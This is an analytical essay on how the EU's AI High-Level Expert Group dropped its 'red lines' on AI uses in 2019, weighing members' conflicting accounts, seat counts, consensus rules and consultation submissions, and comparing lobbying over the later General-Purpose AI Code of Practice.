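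Some of his objections were unrelated to red lines, so restoring his list would not have answered them. In excerpts republished as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he dismissed the central idea of "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. In his view, good, robust AI would just help an unscrupulous company behave badly more effectively. He also no longer expected an expert group to write convincing red lines, and thought that realistically only the new European Commission, due to start work later that year, could do it.

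His praise makes him a more believable witness, since someone who only wanted revenge would be unlikely to call the document the best in the world. He was not a neutral observer, though this is no reason to think he made anything up. He said industry had deleted his own work, and he wanted public money for his own profession as the remedy. His slides for the Parliament propose spending 12.5 per cent of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities. His case for moving the debate to the universities he represented was stronger the more industry had captured it.

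### Pachl's accusation and DigitalEurope's answer

Pachl's accusation is more specific than Metzinger's. She told Klöver and Fanta that industry participants, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, liked to play down the risks of AI. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure that the document presented AI particularly favorably and that the term "red lines" was removed.

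Klöver and Fanta paraphrase this claim, but they quote Pachl directly on the group's composition. They don't explain how Bonefeld-Dahl is supposed to have done it, or whether Pachl saw it in a meeting or in written comments, or heard about it from a colleague. The two women were jointly responsible for drafting the group's second document, the policy recommendations, and preliminary talks had already become heated. DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws, while Pachl thought voluntary guidelines were "far too little". Pachl therefore knew Bonefeld-Dahl's views well, and had a reason to present them unfavourably.

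Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In her public statement from the day of publication, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result "a breakthrough" by a very diverse group whose members had "worked hard to find consensus". The statement does not mention red lines. It identifies her as co-rapporteur for the assessment list, so she had no formal responsibility for the red lines and, like most other members, could have influenced them only through meetings and comments. In May 2019 she told *WIRED* that the work had been balanced and not tilted toward industry. She said the group had to "get it right", avoiding misuse without stopping European innovation. She did not respond to EUobserver's later questions.

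Bonefeld-Dahl has publicly denied that industry dominated the group, but in these statements she neither confirms nor denies that she got the term removed. Her silence on this is weak evidence either way. Trade associations often decline to discuss closed negotiations, and she may have seen nothing to apologise for. Their representatives routinely argue against prohibitions their members dislike, and the Commission knew whom she worked for when it appointed her.

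### Smuha's defence of the process

Smuha published her account in August 2019, four months after Metzinger's op-ed. She replies at some length to critics who suspected ethics washing, but never mentions red lines. Readers can therefore only infer how her defence applies to the deletion.

She argues first that because the group adopted its text by consensus, no stakeholder group could impose its views on the others. This is convincing for sentences that a faction wants to add, but less so for sentences it wants to keep out, because under a consensus rule a stubborn minority can block a prohibition that everyone else supports. Metzinger could also have refused to accept any document without red lines, but he would have risked losing guidelines that he considered the best available, while a company that was content to have no guidelines would have risked very little.

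Her second point is that nobody used the right to dissent in writing. This proves little about red lines, because Metzinger signed and still attacked the guidelines in the press by the day after publication. The dissent procedure gave him no obvious way to approve of the document while formally objecting to one deletion.

Smuha's third point is that the most controversial questions often did not divide members by stakeholder group, and she was well placed to make it. She had an interest in defending the process, but she reports that members heavily criticised the timetable and disagreed about the document's tone, which some found too negative and others too optimistic. Pachl's complaint that industry played down the risks could well be one side's account of the same argument.

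### The dispute over long-term risks

The best evidence for Smuha's third point comes from the same article that contains the accusations against industry. The evidence concerns the passage on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness and self-improving AI.

Metzinger and some other members had argued for including these dangers. According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), he has proposed a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that explicitly aims to build conscious AI, an idea from a policy paper he co-wrote in 2015, before the group existed. The passage in the draft was much milder than that proposal. Metzinger conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but he did not think this justified ignoring them.

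Other members thought the passage went too far. Klöver and Fanta name two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had reportedly threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. Smuha does not mention a threat, but she writes that no other point provoked so much discussion. Members argued about the passage until the final hour of their last meeting, which ended on 19 March 2019, a day before the delivery date in Metzinger's slides.

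Smuha also writes that most members agreed that assessing long-term risks was important, but disagreed about whether these particular developments were realistic enough to count as such risks. The public consultation had divided in the same way. Metzinger seems to have kept trying until late in the process. Haggstrom wrote that he and Metzinger had prepared some text together towards the end of the group's work, none of which made it into the final version.

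The footnote in the final text left out the explanation of each danger that Metzinger wanted, but it still named the dangers, which his opponents had not wanted.

The report of the threat to withdraw has only one source. Klöver and Fanta do not identify the person who told them about it, and they quote neither Dignum nor Floridi. Floridi's remarks to EUobserver are about his funding. EUobserver reported that Google and Microsoft funded his research group at Oxford, and that in 2019 he joined a Google advisory council, which the company cancelled a week after announcing it. Floridi replied that he did all his research and advisory work with "full academic freedom". Funding is not a good explanation for this dispute, even if these ties are taken to put Floridi on the industry side. Hardly any company's sales in 2019 depended on whether an ethics document mentioned artificial consciousness,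 whereas several members' employers might have lost business if it had ruled out face recognition. Philosophers can also find talk of conscious machines far-fetched without having industry funding.

If Dignum and Floridi did make the threat, two academics used the same tactic that Metzinger attributes to the companies, and with some success. In that case, a member's willingness to leave may have mattered more than how many allies that member had.

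The dispute also complicates Metzinger's summary in the op-ed, which said the normative substance had been "destroyed" in three areas: long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. These losses seem to have had different causes. Academics reportedly led the resistance on long-term risks, and Smuha writes that the group abandoned its plan to test the assessment list on a few use cases because it ran out of time. Members blame industry only for the concrete applications, where the red lines belonged.

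### What other members recall

Gry Hasselbalch, a co-founder of the Danish organisation DataEthics, sat on the group and wrote down her impressions on the day of publication. In *A human centric approach to AI*, she confirmed that interest groups clashed over how to balance risks against opportunities. But she considered it very simplistic to describe this as "industry" against "civil society", because each camp had competing interests of its own. She also complained about secrecy in ethics initiatives, from the selection of members to the negotiation of the text. Overall, she judged the negotiations a success.

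She treats "red lines/critical concerns" as one topic and does not describe the change of name as a defeat. She believed that Europe needed to "draw a line" in several areas, but she thought mass citizen scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation with an unambiguous message, which ethics guidelines could not provide. Access Now, which also had a seat on the group, similarly urged the Commission to lay down Europe's red lines itself. Its policy analyst Daniel Leufer told EUobserver that the organisation had pushed for red lines inside the group.

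Some members who wanted prohibitions may have given up the term fairly easily because they assumed the prohibitions would fit better in the policy recommendations or a future law. Hasselbalch does not say that anyone reasoned this way at the time, but it would explain why several supporters of red lines signed a document without any.

Metzinger himself told Forschung & Lehre that many members had wanted restrictions on weapons, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. Members could hold the second view without any sympathy for arms manufacturers. In the same interview he blamed the arms lobby for the absence of autonomous weapons from the Commission's 2021 draft law. A year earlier, in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, he and another member, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, had only asked whether the arms industry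 had intervened over a similar gap in the Commission's White Paper on AI. He offered no evidence in either place, so his suspicion seems to have hardened with time. That is a reason for some caution about the ultimatum, which also entered his story late.

In their article, Coeckelbergh and Metzinger wrote that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf", but they were complaining that the Commission had ignored the group's proposals. They did not discuss what industry members had done to the guidelines, so the article does not make Coeckelbergh a second witness to the deletion.

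Two more members described an argument that industry lost. Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, reportedly proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the EU text. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, told EUobserver that there was nothing wrong with the guidelines as such, but that Google's conduct made people angry. Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation recalled the answer as "sorry – but no". The other members were evidently able to refuse a company as large as Google, but Google was asking to add text, which is much harder under a consensus rule than getting text removed.

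### How many witnesses there are

Writers on AI ethics have repeated Metzinger's account so often that it can seem better supported than it is. Writing in *Nature* within weeks, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler cited Metzinger's experience, and *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* states as fact that industry removed the red lines. Both rely on Metzinger, so neither adds a new witness.

Two named members, Metzinger and Pachl, said that industry representatives pressed to remove the term. Their accounts are not fully independent, since they spoke to the same journalists at about the same time and both had wanted stronger rules than they got. But they represented organisations with different interests, and neither Smuha nor Bonefeld-Dahl denies that industry members argued against the term, so their claim is reasonable to believe. It is less certain that industry pressure decided the matter,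 since members could not agree on how worrying the listed practices were.

Metzinger is the only source for the ultimatum and for the instruction that Ala-Pietilä, the chair, allegedly gave. Ala-Pietilä and Bergmann, who worked on the list with Metzinger and was employed by one of the companies in the group, are best placed to confirm or correct his account. None of the journalists who reported the story quotes either of them.

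## Who sat on the groups and how they decided

Metzinger and Pachl both blame industry members for the loss of the red lines. By most counts, companies held 23 of the AI HLEG's 52 seats, short of a majority. But the group worked by consensus, which could have allowed far fewer members to block a text.

### Counting the 52

Metzinger's slides for the European Parliament divide the group's 52 members into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta also counted 23 from companies, but added the lobbying associations for a total of 26 industry representatives. They also reported ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Combining their industry total with Metzinger's figures for academia and civil society gives 55 people, three more than the group had.

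The surplus of three comes from the associations. If Metzinger's 23 covers only companies, he must have put the associations under academia or civil society, and moving them to industry leaves those two categories with 26 members instead of 29. His 23 may already include some associations, in which case 26 is too high. *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (European Commission, 2018) names all 52 members but not their employers, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

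Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told a member of the European Parliament that the group ended with 50 members, after some left and others replaced them from a reserve list.

| Source | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's slides, March 2019 | 23 | 19 | 10 | Not listed separately | 52 |
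| Klöver and Fanta, April 2019 | 26, with associations | Not given | 10 | Not given | 52 |
| Breton, final membership | 23 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 50 |

The usual count of ten seems to overstate civil society's strength, because four of the ten worked for government agencies or public authorities, according to Breton's figures. The Commission tried to replace members with people of a similar profile, so the ten in the 2019 counts probably included some public bodies too. If so, Klöver and Fanta counted too many consumer and civil rights organisations.

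Members are also hard to sort into these columns. Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, collected their present and past affiliations from CVs and biographies. His table appears to show business ties for 32 members and academic ties for 29. If so, at least nine people had both, which a count with one label per person would not show. Bergmann counts as industry in any of these tallies, although he helped to write the red lines.

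A company can also be represented in a group in several ways. Pachl complained to Klöver and Fanta that SAP was in effect represented three times, by its employee Markus Noga, by DigitalEurope, and by the chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. She also pointed out that the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

Metzinger counts only four philosophers in his slides, and Klöver and Fanta count only four experts in ethics, which is very few for a group writing an ethics document. But more of them would not necessarily have kept the red lines in, since two of the academics reportedly fought hardest against the passage on long-term risks.

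### Why there were so many companies

The European Commission had planned a much smaller group. Its *Call for applications for the selection of members*, published in March 2018, provided for "up to 30 members". Breton said the number of companies reflected the breadth of the work, because the group had to write investment and policy recommendations as well as ethics guidelines. He said the Commission also wanted businesses of different types and sizes from different sectors.

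This is a good reason to have many companies in a group that advises on investment, but a weaker one to have them decide which uses of AI nobody should be allowed to sell. The Commission could have appointed two groups, but it appointed one and divided it into two working groups. The rules required all members to adopt both documents.

### Whose interests counted as a conflict

According to Palladino, 19 of the 52 members sat in a personal capacity. One represented an interest shared by several stakeholders, on behalf of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms. Thirty represented single organisations, including companies, universities, trade unions and consumer groups, and two represented public bodies.

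Under the call for applications, only the 19 had to declare their interests. For everyone else, the Commission published the name of the organisation and the interest it represented. This was reasonable up to a point, since Google's representative, for example, was there to speak for Google, and declaring that he worked there would have added no information.

The system works less well when a member has outside interests that their membership category does not reveal. A professor sent by a university counted as the representative of an organisation, so the call did not require a declaration of interests even if a technology company paid for the professor's laboratory.

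Breton said that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations it did receive. Outsiders have found this hard to check. A researcher wrote in a March 2026 access request, *AI HLEG Declarations of Interest and internal administrative files*, that the full declarations were not on the public register, and also asked for the list of applicants and the reasons for choosing the 52. The Commission extended its deadline to 20 April, missed it, and later replied with several attachments.

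For the AI Act, the Commission has separated experts from interested parties. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported in March 2025 that members of the new scientific panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and that their declarations will be public. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 members and that a separate advisory forum of 174 includes industry, academia and civil society. Under these rules, Uszkoreit, who represented Google in the AI HLEG, could have joined the forum but not the panel.

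### What the rules said about voting

The European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* followed the standard template, under which the group was to decide by consensus "as far as possible" and otherwise by a simple majority vote of its members. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the group revised its rules in August 2019, after the guidelines appeared. But the call for applications already provided for voting, so members could have voted on the red lines in 2018.

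A simple majority of 52 members is 27, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If every industry member had opposed a ban and everyone else had supported it, the ban would have passed by 29 to 23 with 23 industry members, but failed on a 26 to 26 tie if three trade associations were also counted as industry. The members are unlikely to have voted strictly in these blocs, but the example shows that industry was close to being able to block a proposal even if decisions did not require consensus.

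The rules do not define consensus or specify who decides that it has failed, which probably gave the chair, Ala-Pietilä, a good deal of influence. If a few members refused to accept the term "red lines", he could look for a compromise, drop the term, or suggest a vote that would have left a large group of members publicly on the losing side. Most chairs would avoid such a vote, particularly when the guidelines are voluntary and the losers include the companies that are supposed to follow them.

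Smuha described a right to dissent, which the rules give to members who "have voted against or abstained". On a strict reading, members had a right to a published dissent only if the group held a vote, and its preference for consensus made a vote unlikely.

### A worked example

Consensus is much harder on a prohibition than it looks, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each of the 52 members has a 2 per cent chance of maintaining an objection to a particular ban, and that they decide independently. Each member then has a 98 per cent chance of accepting it. For the ban to survive, all 52 must accept it, and the probability of that is

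0.98^52 ≈ 0.35.

If one objection can block a ban and each of the 52 members has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, the ban fails about two times in three. If the chance is 5 per cent, the ban survives with probability 0.95^52, or about 7 per cent. In a majority vote it would pass almost surely in both cases, because defeating it would take 26 members and on average only about one would object at 2 per cent and between two and three at 5 per cent.

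The size of the group matters a great deal here:

| Number of members | Ban survives if each has a 2% chance of objecting | Ban survives if each has a 5% chance of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 16, as in Germany's Data Ethics Commission | 72% | 44% |
| 30, the maximum first planned for the AI HLEG | 55% | 21% |
| 52, the AI HLEG as appointed | 35% | 7% |

The Commission expanded the group from 30 members to 52, which made it more representative but, on these assumptions, also made any given ban considerably less likely to survive. A list of bans is even less likely to survive intact. If objections to different bans are also independent, all four red lines that became critical concerns would get through a group of 52 only about 1.5 per cent of the time, even at the lower rate of objection.

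The percentages are invented, and the assumption that members decide independently is certainly false, because members from companies with similar products are likely to object to the same things. If the 23 company members always acted as a bloc with the same 2 per cent chance of objecting as each of the other 29 members, there would in effect be only 30 decisions, and the ban would survive 55 per cent of the time. But a bloc with money at stake would probably object more readily. If it had a 50 per cent chance of objecting, the ban would survive only 28 per cent of the time.

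The arithmetic also leaves out bargaining. An objector may give way in exchange for something else, or because holding up 51 colleagues is embarrassing. The others may instead soften the text, offering a weaker wording that the objector can accept. A consensus rule encourages softening because members can all agree to call citizen scoring a concern without settling their argument about it.

The rule also formally allowed any member to insist on keeping the December draft's ban on government scoring, but all of them signed the final text without it.

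### Did members divide by sector?

On Smuha's examples, such as artificial general intelligence, opinions often did not follow stakeholder groups. Palladino's study covers a subject closer to red lines. Palladino examined whether the members formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes and a policy goal. The study coded the ideas in articles, reports and public statements by 40 of the 52 members, mostly from before the group existed.

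The members agreed on a lot in writing. Twenty-eight wrote that AI has both potential and risks, 25 favoured "human-centric" AI, and 23 called for transparency. The only disagreement Palladino found was over regulation. Members from business warned against heavy-handed rules, while those from civil society and the "more engaged members" wanted specific legislation. Even so, their positions were closer than in earlier debates about technology.

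This is the best independent support for Metzinger's account of who stood where. A red line is much more like a regulation than a prediction about artificial general intelligence, so members could easily have divided by sector over red lines but not over such predictions. Still, Palladino studied what members had published, not what they did in the group. For some members, the study used their organisations' position papers, which may not reflect the members' own views. None of the 20 most widely shared ideas in the study is a prohibition, which suggests that the group started with little agreement about bans.

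Palladino judges the group favourably overall, finding that its members were strongly committed to fundamental rights and influenced later policy. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found significant deficits in the group's second document, including problems of representation and expertise and a failure to acknowledge questions of power. MIT Technology Review used the phrase "heavily captured by industry" when reporting Veale's disappointment with the group's work. The two assessments can be reconciled. A consumer organisation and a software company can both sincerely endorse transparency and human-centric AI, so a study that counts shared ideas will find agreement between them, even though their disagreement appears only when someone proposes that the company stop selling a product.

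### Groups with fewer companies

If company seats were the main cause, groups with fewer of them should keep more prohibitions. The comparison gives only limited support to this.

The expert group that helped to prepare the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, was about as large as the AI HLEG but had a much smaller share of company members. The OECD lists 55 members. Thirty-three belonged to national delegations or the European Commission, although several of these were researchers rather than officials. Four represented business through the OECD's business advisory committee, and five of the 13 invited experts came from firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI. Company members therefore made up nine of the 55, or 16 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the AI HLEG. Two members represented civil society, two represented trade unions and one represented the technical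 community. The OECD's principles still contain no list of forbidden uses. Governments have their own reasons to avoid prohibitions, especially on surveillance and weapons, so replacing companies with officials does not necessarily lead to red lines.

Nozha Boujemaa, who chaired the AI HLEG's working group on ethics, and Robert Kroplewski, an adviser to the Polish government, belonged to both groups.

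UNESCO's Ad Hoc Expert Group, which prepared the first draft of its recommendation on AI ethics in 2020, had 24 members, less than half as many as the AI HLEG. Governments then negotiated the text, so the final wording is poor evidence of what the experts alone could agree on.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission fits the theory better. The justice and interior ministries set it up in 2018 with 16 experts, few of them from business. Its October 2019 report sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by their potential for harm and proposed a complete or partial ban for the highest level. The AI HLEG had published its guidelines, without red lines, half a year earlier.

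But comparing the German commission with the AI HLEG cannot isolate the effect of having fewer companies, because the two groups also differed in size and mandate. The German commission was less than a third of the size, which on the arithmetic above would have roughly doubled a ban's chances. It also had a mandate to recommend regulation, and bans are normal in proposals for regulation.

The AI HLEG's own later work is a better test of the mandate's effect. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the group published its policy recommendations under the same rules. According to Smuha, it used them to call for exploring binding regulation to tackle the critical concerns. The recommendations still did not list bans. But companies that would not accept red lines in a voluntary document did accept a sentence inviting legislators to consider binding rules on the same subjects,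 so the kind of document evidently made some difference.

A text can also lose a restriction when no company representatives help draft it. MIT Technology Review reported that a leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, while the official version called only for a "broad European debate". Veale was not surprised, because in his experience the Commission often takes a more extreme position in early drafts as a political tactic. Companies could have lobbied the officials without being among the drafters.

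### Attendance, drafting and speaking

At the AI HLEG's first meeting, in June 2018, 44 members attended and eight, including Floridi, sent apologies. The Commission could replace anyone who missed two meetings in a row. Twenty Commission officials and 11 observers from other bodies also attended, though no count of the group includes them. Observers had no vote, but the chair could let them speak. The officials had more influence, because one of them presided until the Commission announced that it had appointed Ala-Pietilä as chair, and they had prepared the lists of themes that members discussed.

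A headcount also doesn't show who wrote the text. At the start, the views of Metzinger and Bergmann mattered more for the red lines than the 23 to 29 split among members.

Members discussed the ethics guidelines in four small groups, each with its own rapporteur, and then reported back. Someone raised concerns about "specific uses of AI, for example in military systems", and about the need for limits on what should be done with the technology. This was more than three months before red lines appeared in the group's published plan. Someone also argued that the guidelines must not lead to over-regulation or under-regulation, and that this was critical if industry and citizens were to accept them. The minutes don't record who made either remark.

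Palladino also could not reconstruct how the members' discussions led to the text, because the Commission had not published transcripts.

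## Lobbying and consultation records

The AI HLEG's minutes do not record which member asked for what, but outsiders who wanted to change its text usually had to write to the group. Their submissions often quote the sentences they disliked, so a reader can check whether those sentences changed in the next draft. The group asked for public comments on the ethics guidelines after it had dropped its red lines, so the submissions can help explain only the revisions of early 2019, not the removal of the red lines. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025, has a fuller record of drafts, lobbying papers and interviews.

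### What the records are

Some respondents to a consultation publish their own submissions. Researchers can request the rest from the institution under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives people in the EU a right of access to its documents. Lanamäki, in *Stakeholder consultations on AI guidelines*, used this right to obtain records of a 2024 consultation on the AI Act's prohibited practices. Lobby registers are another source. The German parliament's register includes position papers such as *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which warns that the Code risked creating "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Journalists and campaigners also obtain papers that lobbyists meant to keep confidential.

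Meeting registers show who had access to officials, but not what they asked for or whether they got it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, used lobby data and internal documents in *Byte by byte* (2023) to argue that technology companies had disproportionate access that year. It also argued that they had largely kept new requirements for the most general AI models out of the AI Act. Anyone can check the first claim by counting meetings, but checking the second requires comparing what companies wanted with what legislators wrote, as LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EUs roll back of digital rights* later did for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

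Comparisons of this kind easily produce false matches. If a trade association asks in January for a sentence to be deleted and the sentence is gone in April, the drafters may have done what the association asked. But they may have already decided to cut it, or a data protection authority may have objected to it for a different reason. With several hundred submissions, almost any edit will match someone's request. A match is better evidence of influence if the request was specific and came before the change, and if few others asked for the same thing. Counting the same respondent's refused requests also helps, but people looking for influence tend to leave these out.

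### What respondents asked the AI HLEG for

The group received 506 contributions through its web form, according to *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023). The Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* show in detail what an industry-friendly respondent wanted. The Center is a non-profit research institute with staff in Washington and Brussels, affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. It complained of the draft's "overall negative tone" and commented on all five practices that the group listed as critical concerns.

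| Concern | What the Center asked for | What the group did in April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Do not make consent the standard for facial recognition in public places | Mostly agreed, but required a clear basis in existing law |
| Covert AI | Delete the rule that people should know when they are dealing with AI | Refused, and added a stricter rule under transparency |
| Citizen scoring | Do not reject all systematic scoring by government | Deleted "never", but extended the concern to private actors |
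| Lethal autonomous weapons | Leave decisions about them out of the group's work | Refused |
| Long-term risks | Exclude them, or add a section on long-term benefits | Moved the examples to a footnote |

The request on scoring targeted the only flat prohibition in the draft. The Center for Data Innovation quoted the statement that citizens "should never be subject" to systematic scoring by government, and argued that schools and credit agencies had scored people for years. It did not comment on the milder entry about scoring in the draft's list of concerns, and the expert group kept that entry in revised form.

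The group met this specific request, which can reasonably be counted as evidence, though not strong evidence, that outside pressure contributed to the deletion. The December draft already mentioned scoring in schools, so the members did not need a think tank to point it out, and the two passages on scoring conflicted anyway. Other respondents may have made the same request. The Center's example of credit ratings was also not very relevant, since private companies usually produce them and the sentence concerned governments.

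The respondent's record on other points was mixed, which suggests that it was not dictating the text. It asked the group not to endorse any mechanism for signing up to the guidelines, and the promised mechanism disappeared. It questioned how a right to opt out could work for facial recognition, and the group removed that right from the principle of autonomy. It also wanted the group to drop transparency and explainability and to stop using the word "requirements", but the final guidelines have seven requirements, including transparency. It objected to the draft presenting AI and ethics as a trade-off, but the group responded to the consultation by writing more about trade-offs.

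### Humanists and churches

The European Humanist Federation criticised the same chapter from the opposite position in its *Stakeholders' Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, which the Commission released on request. The federation found it "highly alarming" that the group could not agree on such basic threats. It had "the intuition" that the economic and strategic benefits of AI were behind many of the disagreements, but offered no evidence.

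The federation's proposals were fairly mild given how alarmed it was. On autonomous weapons, it asked for a wider public debate, which a new European observatory of AI could steer. It wanted humans to keep control whenever lives were in danger, and argued that even informed consent was not enough to justify a system. It also wanted the definition of trustworthy AI to include a third component, under which society would control the technology "on an ongoing basis". In April, the group added lawfulness as the third component instead. The federation also complained that the draft treated discrimination as a technical matter instead of a critical concern. The April list kept the same five subjects, so discrimination was still not on it.

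Commission officials had met the federation and several religious bodies on 9 January 2019. According to the Commission's report, *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Conference of European Churches asked what role military interests played in EU research on AI. An official replied that the EU had no army and funded strictly civilian research, with extra ethical scrutiny for projects that could also have military uses. A Flemish humanist association asked about enforcement and about work at the United Nations, but the recorded answer covers only the second question. When the federation asked what would follow the guidelines, officials called them a first step. The report doesn't mention anyone asking for a prohibition.

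If the group had published its earlier list of red lines and asked whether to keep it, the submissions would be much better evidence of what the public wanted.

In its 2020 consultation on the White Paper on AI, the Commission asked about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by cameras in public places. Rugani reports that 28 per cent of respondents wanted a general ban in public spaces, while 29 per cent wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation first and 20 per cent wanted more conditions. Of the 1,215 contributions, 352 came from business, 406 from individuals and 160 from civil society.

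Consultation respondents are not a representative sample of the public. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) analysed the later consultation on the AI Act's prohibitions for the Commission. It found that industry organisations and companies providing or using AI made up over 47 per cent of respondents, while ordinary citizens made up less than 6 per cent.

### What the consultation changed

Rugani believes the group took many suggestions into account and repeats another scholar's judgement that the consultation made it more ambitious. The changes he lists include a new requirement on social and environmental well-being, more attention to workers, and a section on tensions between principles. The group also removed the principle of "do good" because it could not be a moral imperative in every case.

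None of his examples is a change to the critical concerns, but one may explain part of what happened to them. In that example, the group aligned its terminology with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This is consistent with the revision of the passage on identification, where the group replaced its own default assumption about consent with a reference to existing law. The Center for Data Innovation disliked the same passage, but it also wanted the EU to amend the GDPR, so it is unlikely to have been pleased with the replacement.

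### How experts drafted the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many different tasks. It requires the providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice.

The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and they started in September 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. The experts chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risks. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025. The third draft had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk. According to *Third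 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this draft still lacked the clarity intended for the final version. The final version was due in May, but the Commission published it on 10 July.

Under this procedure, unlike the AI HLEG's, the chairs wrote the text and participants did not have to agree to it. A company therefore could not keep a sentence out simply by maintaining an objection.

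Companies could still refuse to sign. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, reports that Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and that Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign". Metzinger described much the same leverage when he said companies had threatened to leave the expert group. Companies have this leverage whenever a text is voluntary, whatever the voting rule.

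### How discrimination became optional

The Code mostly sets out which risks a provider must look for and reduce, and does not list forbidden uses of AI. Removing a risk from its list therefore does not permit anything that was previously banned. Illegal discrimination, for example, is still illegal, but the drafts differed on whether the company that builds a model had to check for it.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Other risks to fundamental rights |
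|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | No entry of their own |
| Second draft, December 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | "Additional risks for consideration", which were optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the optional list | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not on the list of specified risks, but providers have to consider it when they look for further ones | The same |

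The final text's mandatory list covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the third draft, a provider had to check for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The final version is somewhat stricter. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes it as an attempt to "split the difference", because providers must also list other risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. But each provider then decides which of these are systemic.

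Suppose thousands of employers use recruitment software built on the same model, and the model ranks applicants with foreign names lower. The second draft required the model's provider to investigate this. Under the final text, the provider must consider the possibility, but can conclude that it is not a systemic risk and leave it to the software's makers.

According to Gilbert + Tobin, the chairs explained the change by saying that developers do not know all the uses of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for applications that infringe human rights. The AI Act gives some support to each side. Its definition of systemic risk explicitly covers negative effects on fundamental rights, which counts against the chairs' argument. But the same definition requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models,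 and quite simple software can discriminate against job applicants.

The chairs' argument is less convincing because the duties of those other companies did not yet apply, and the EU has since postponed them. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, will now apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants must rely mainly on ordinary discrimination and data protection law.

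### Did Google and Microsoft get this changed?

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to EU member states. Both companies argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk, and it was optional in the next draft.

The companies asked for a change to a single item and the drafters made it, which is a closer match than any in the AI HLEG's consultation. The identical wording is evidence that the two companies coordinated, or at least copied from the same source, but it does not show that they persuaded the chairs. The chairs may have found the argument about later users convincing on its own merits, although Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the large technology companies had long sought to shift responsibility to those users.

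The investigators found a more direct case of softening in the rules on copyright. An earlier draft prohibited "copyright infringing uses of the model", but in the third draft this became a call for "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output. The companies had also objected to checking whether datasets bought from others infringed copyright, and the duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" was reduced to making reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. Under both changes, a company can comply with the Code by making reasonable efforts, even if they fail.

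The companies did not get everything they wanted. For example, they objected to external evaluation, but the final Code still provides for outside evaluators to test the most advanced models.

### Who decides that a risk is unacceptable

Under the final Code, the provider is the first to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It writes a safety framework, sets its own criteria for how much of each risk it will accept, and explains them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then commits to developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

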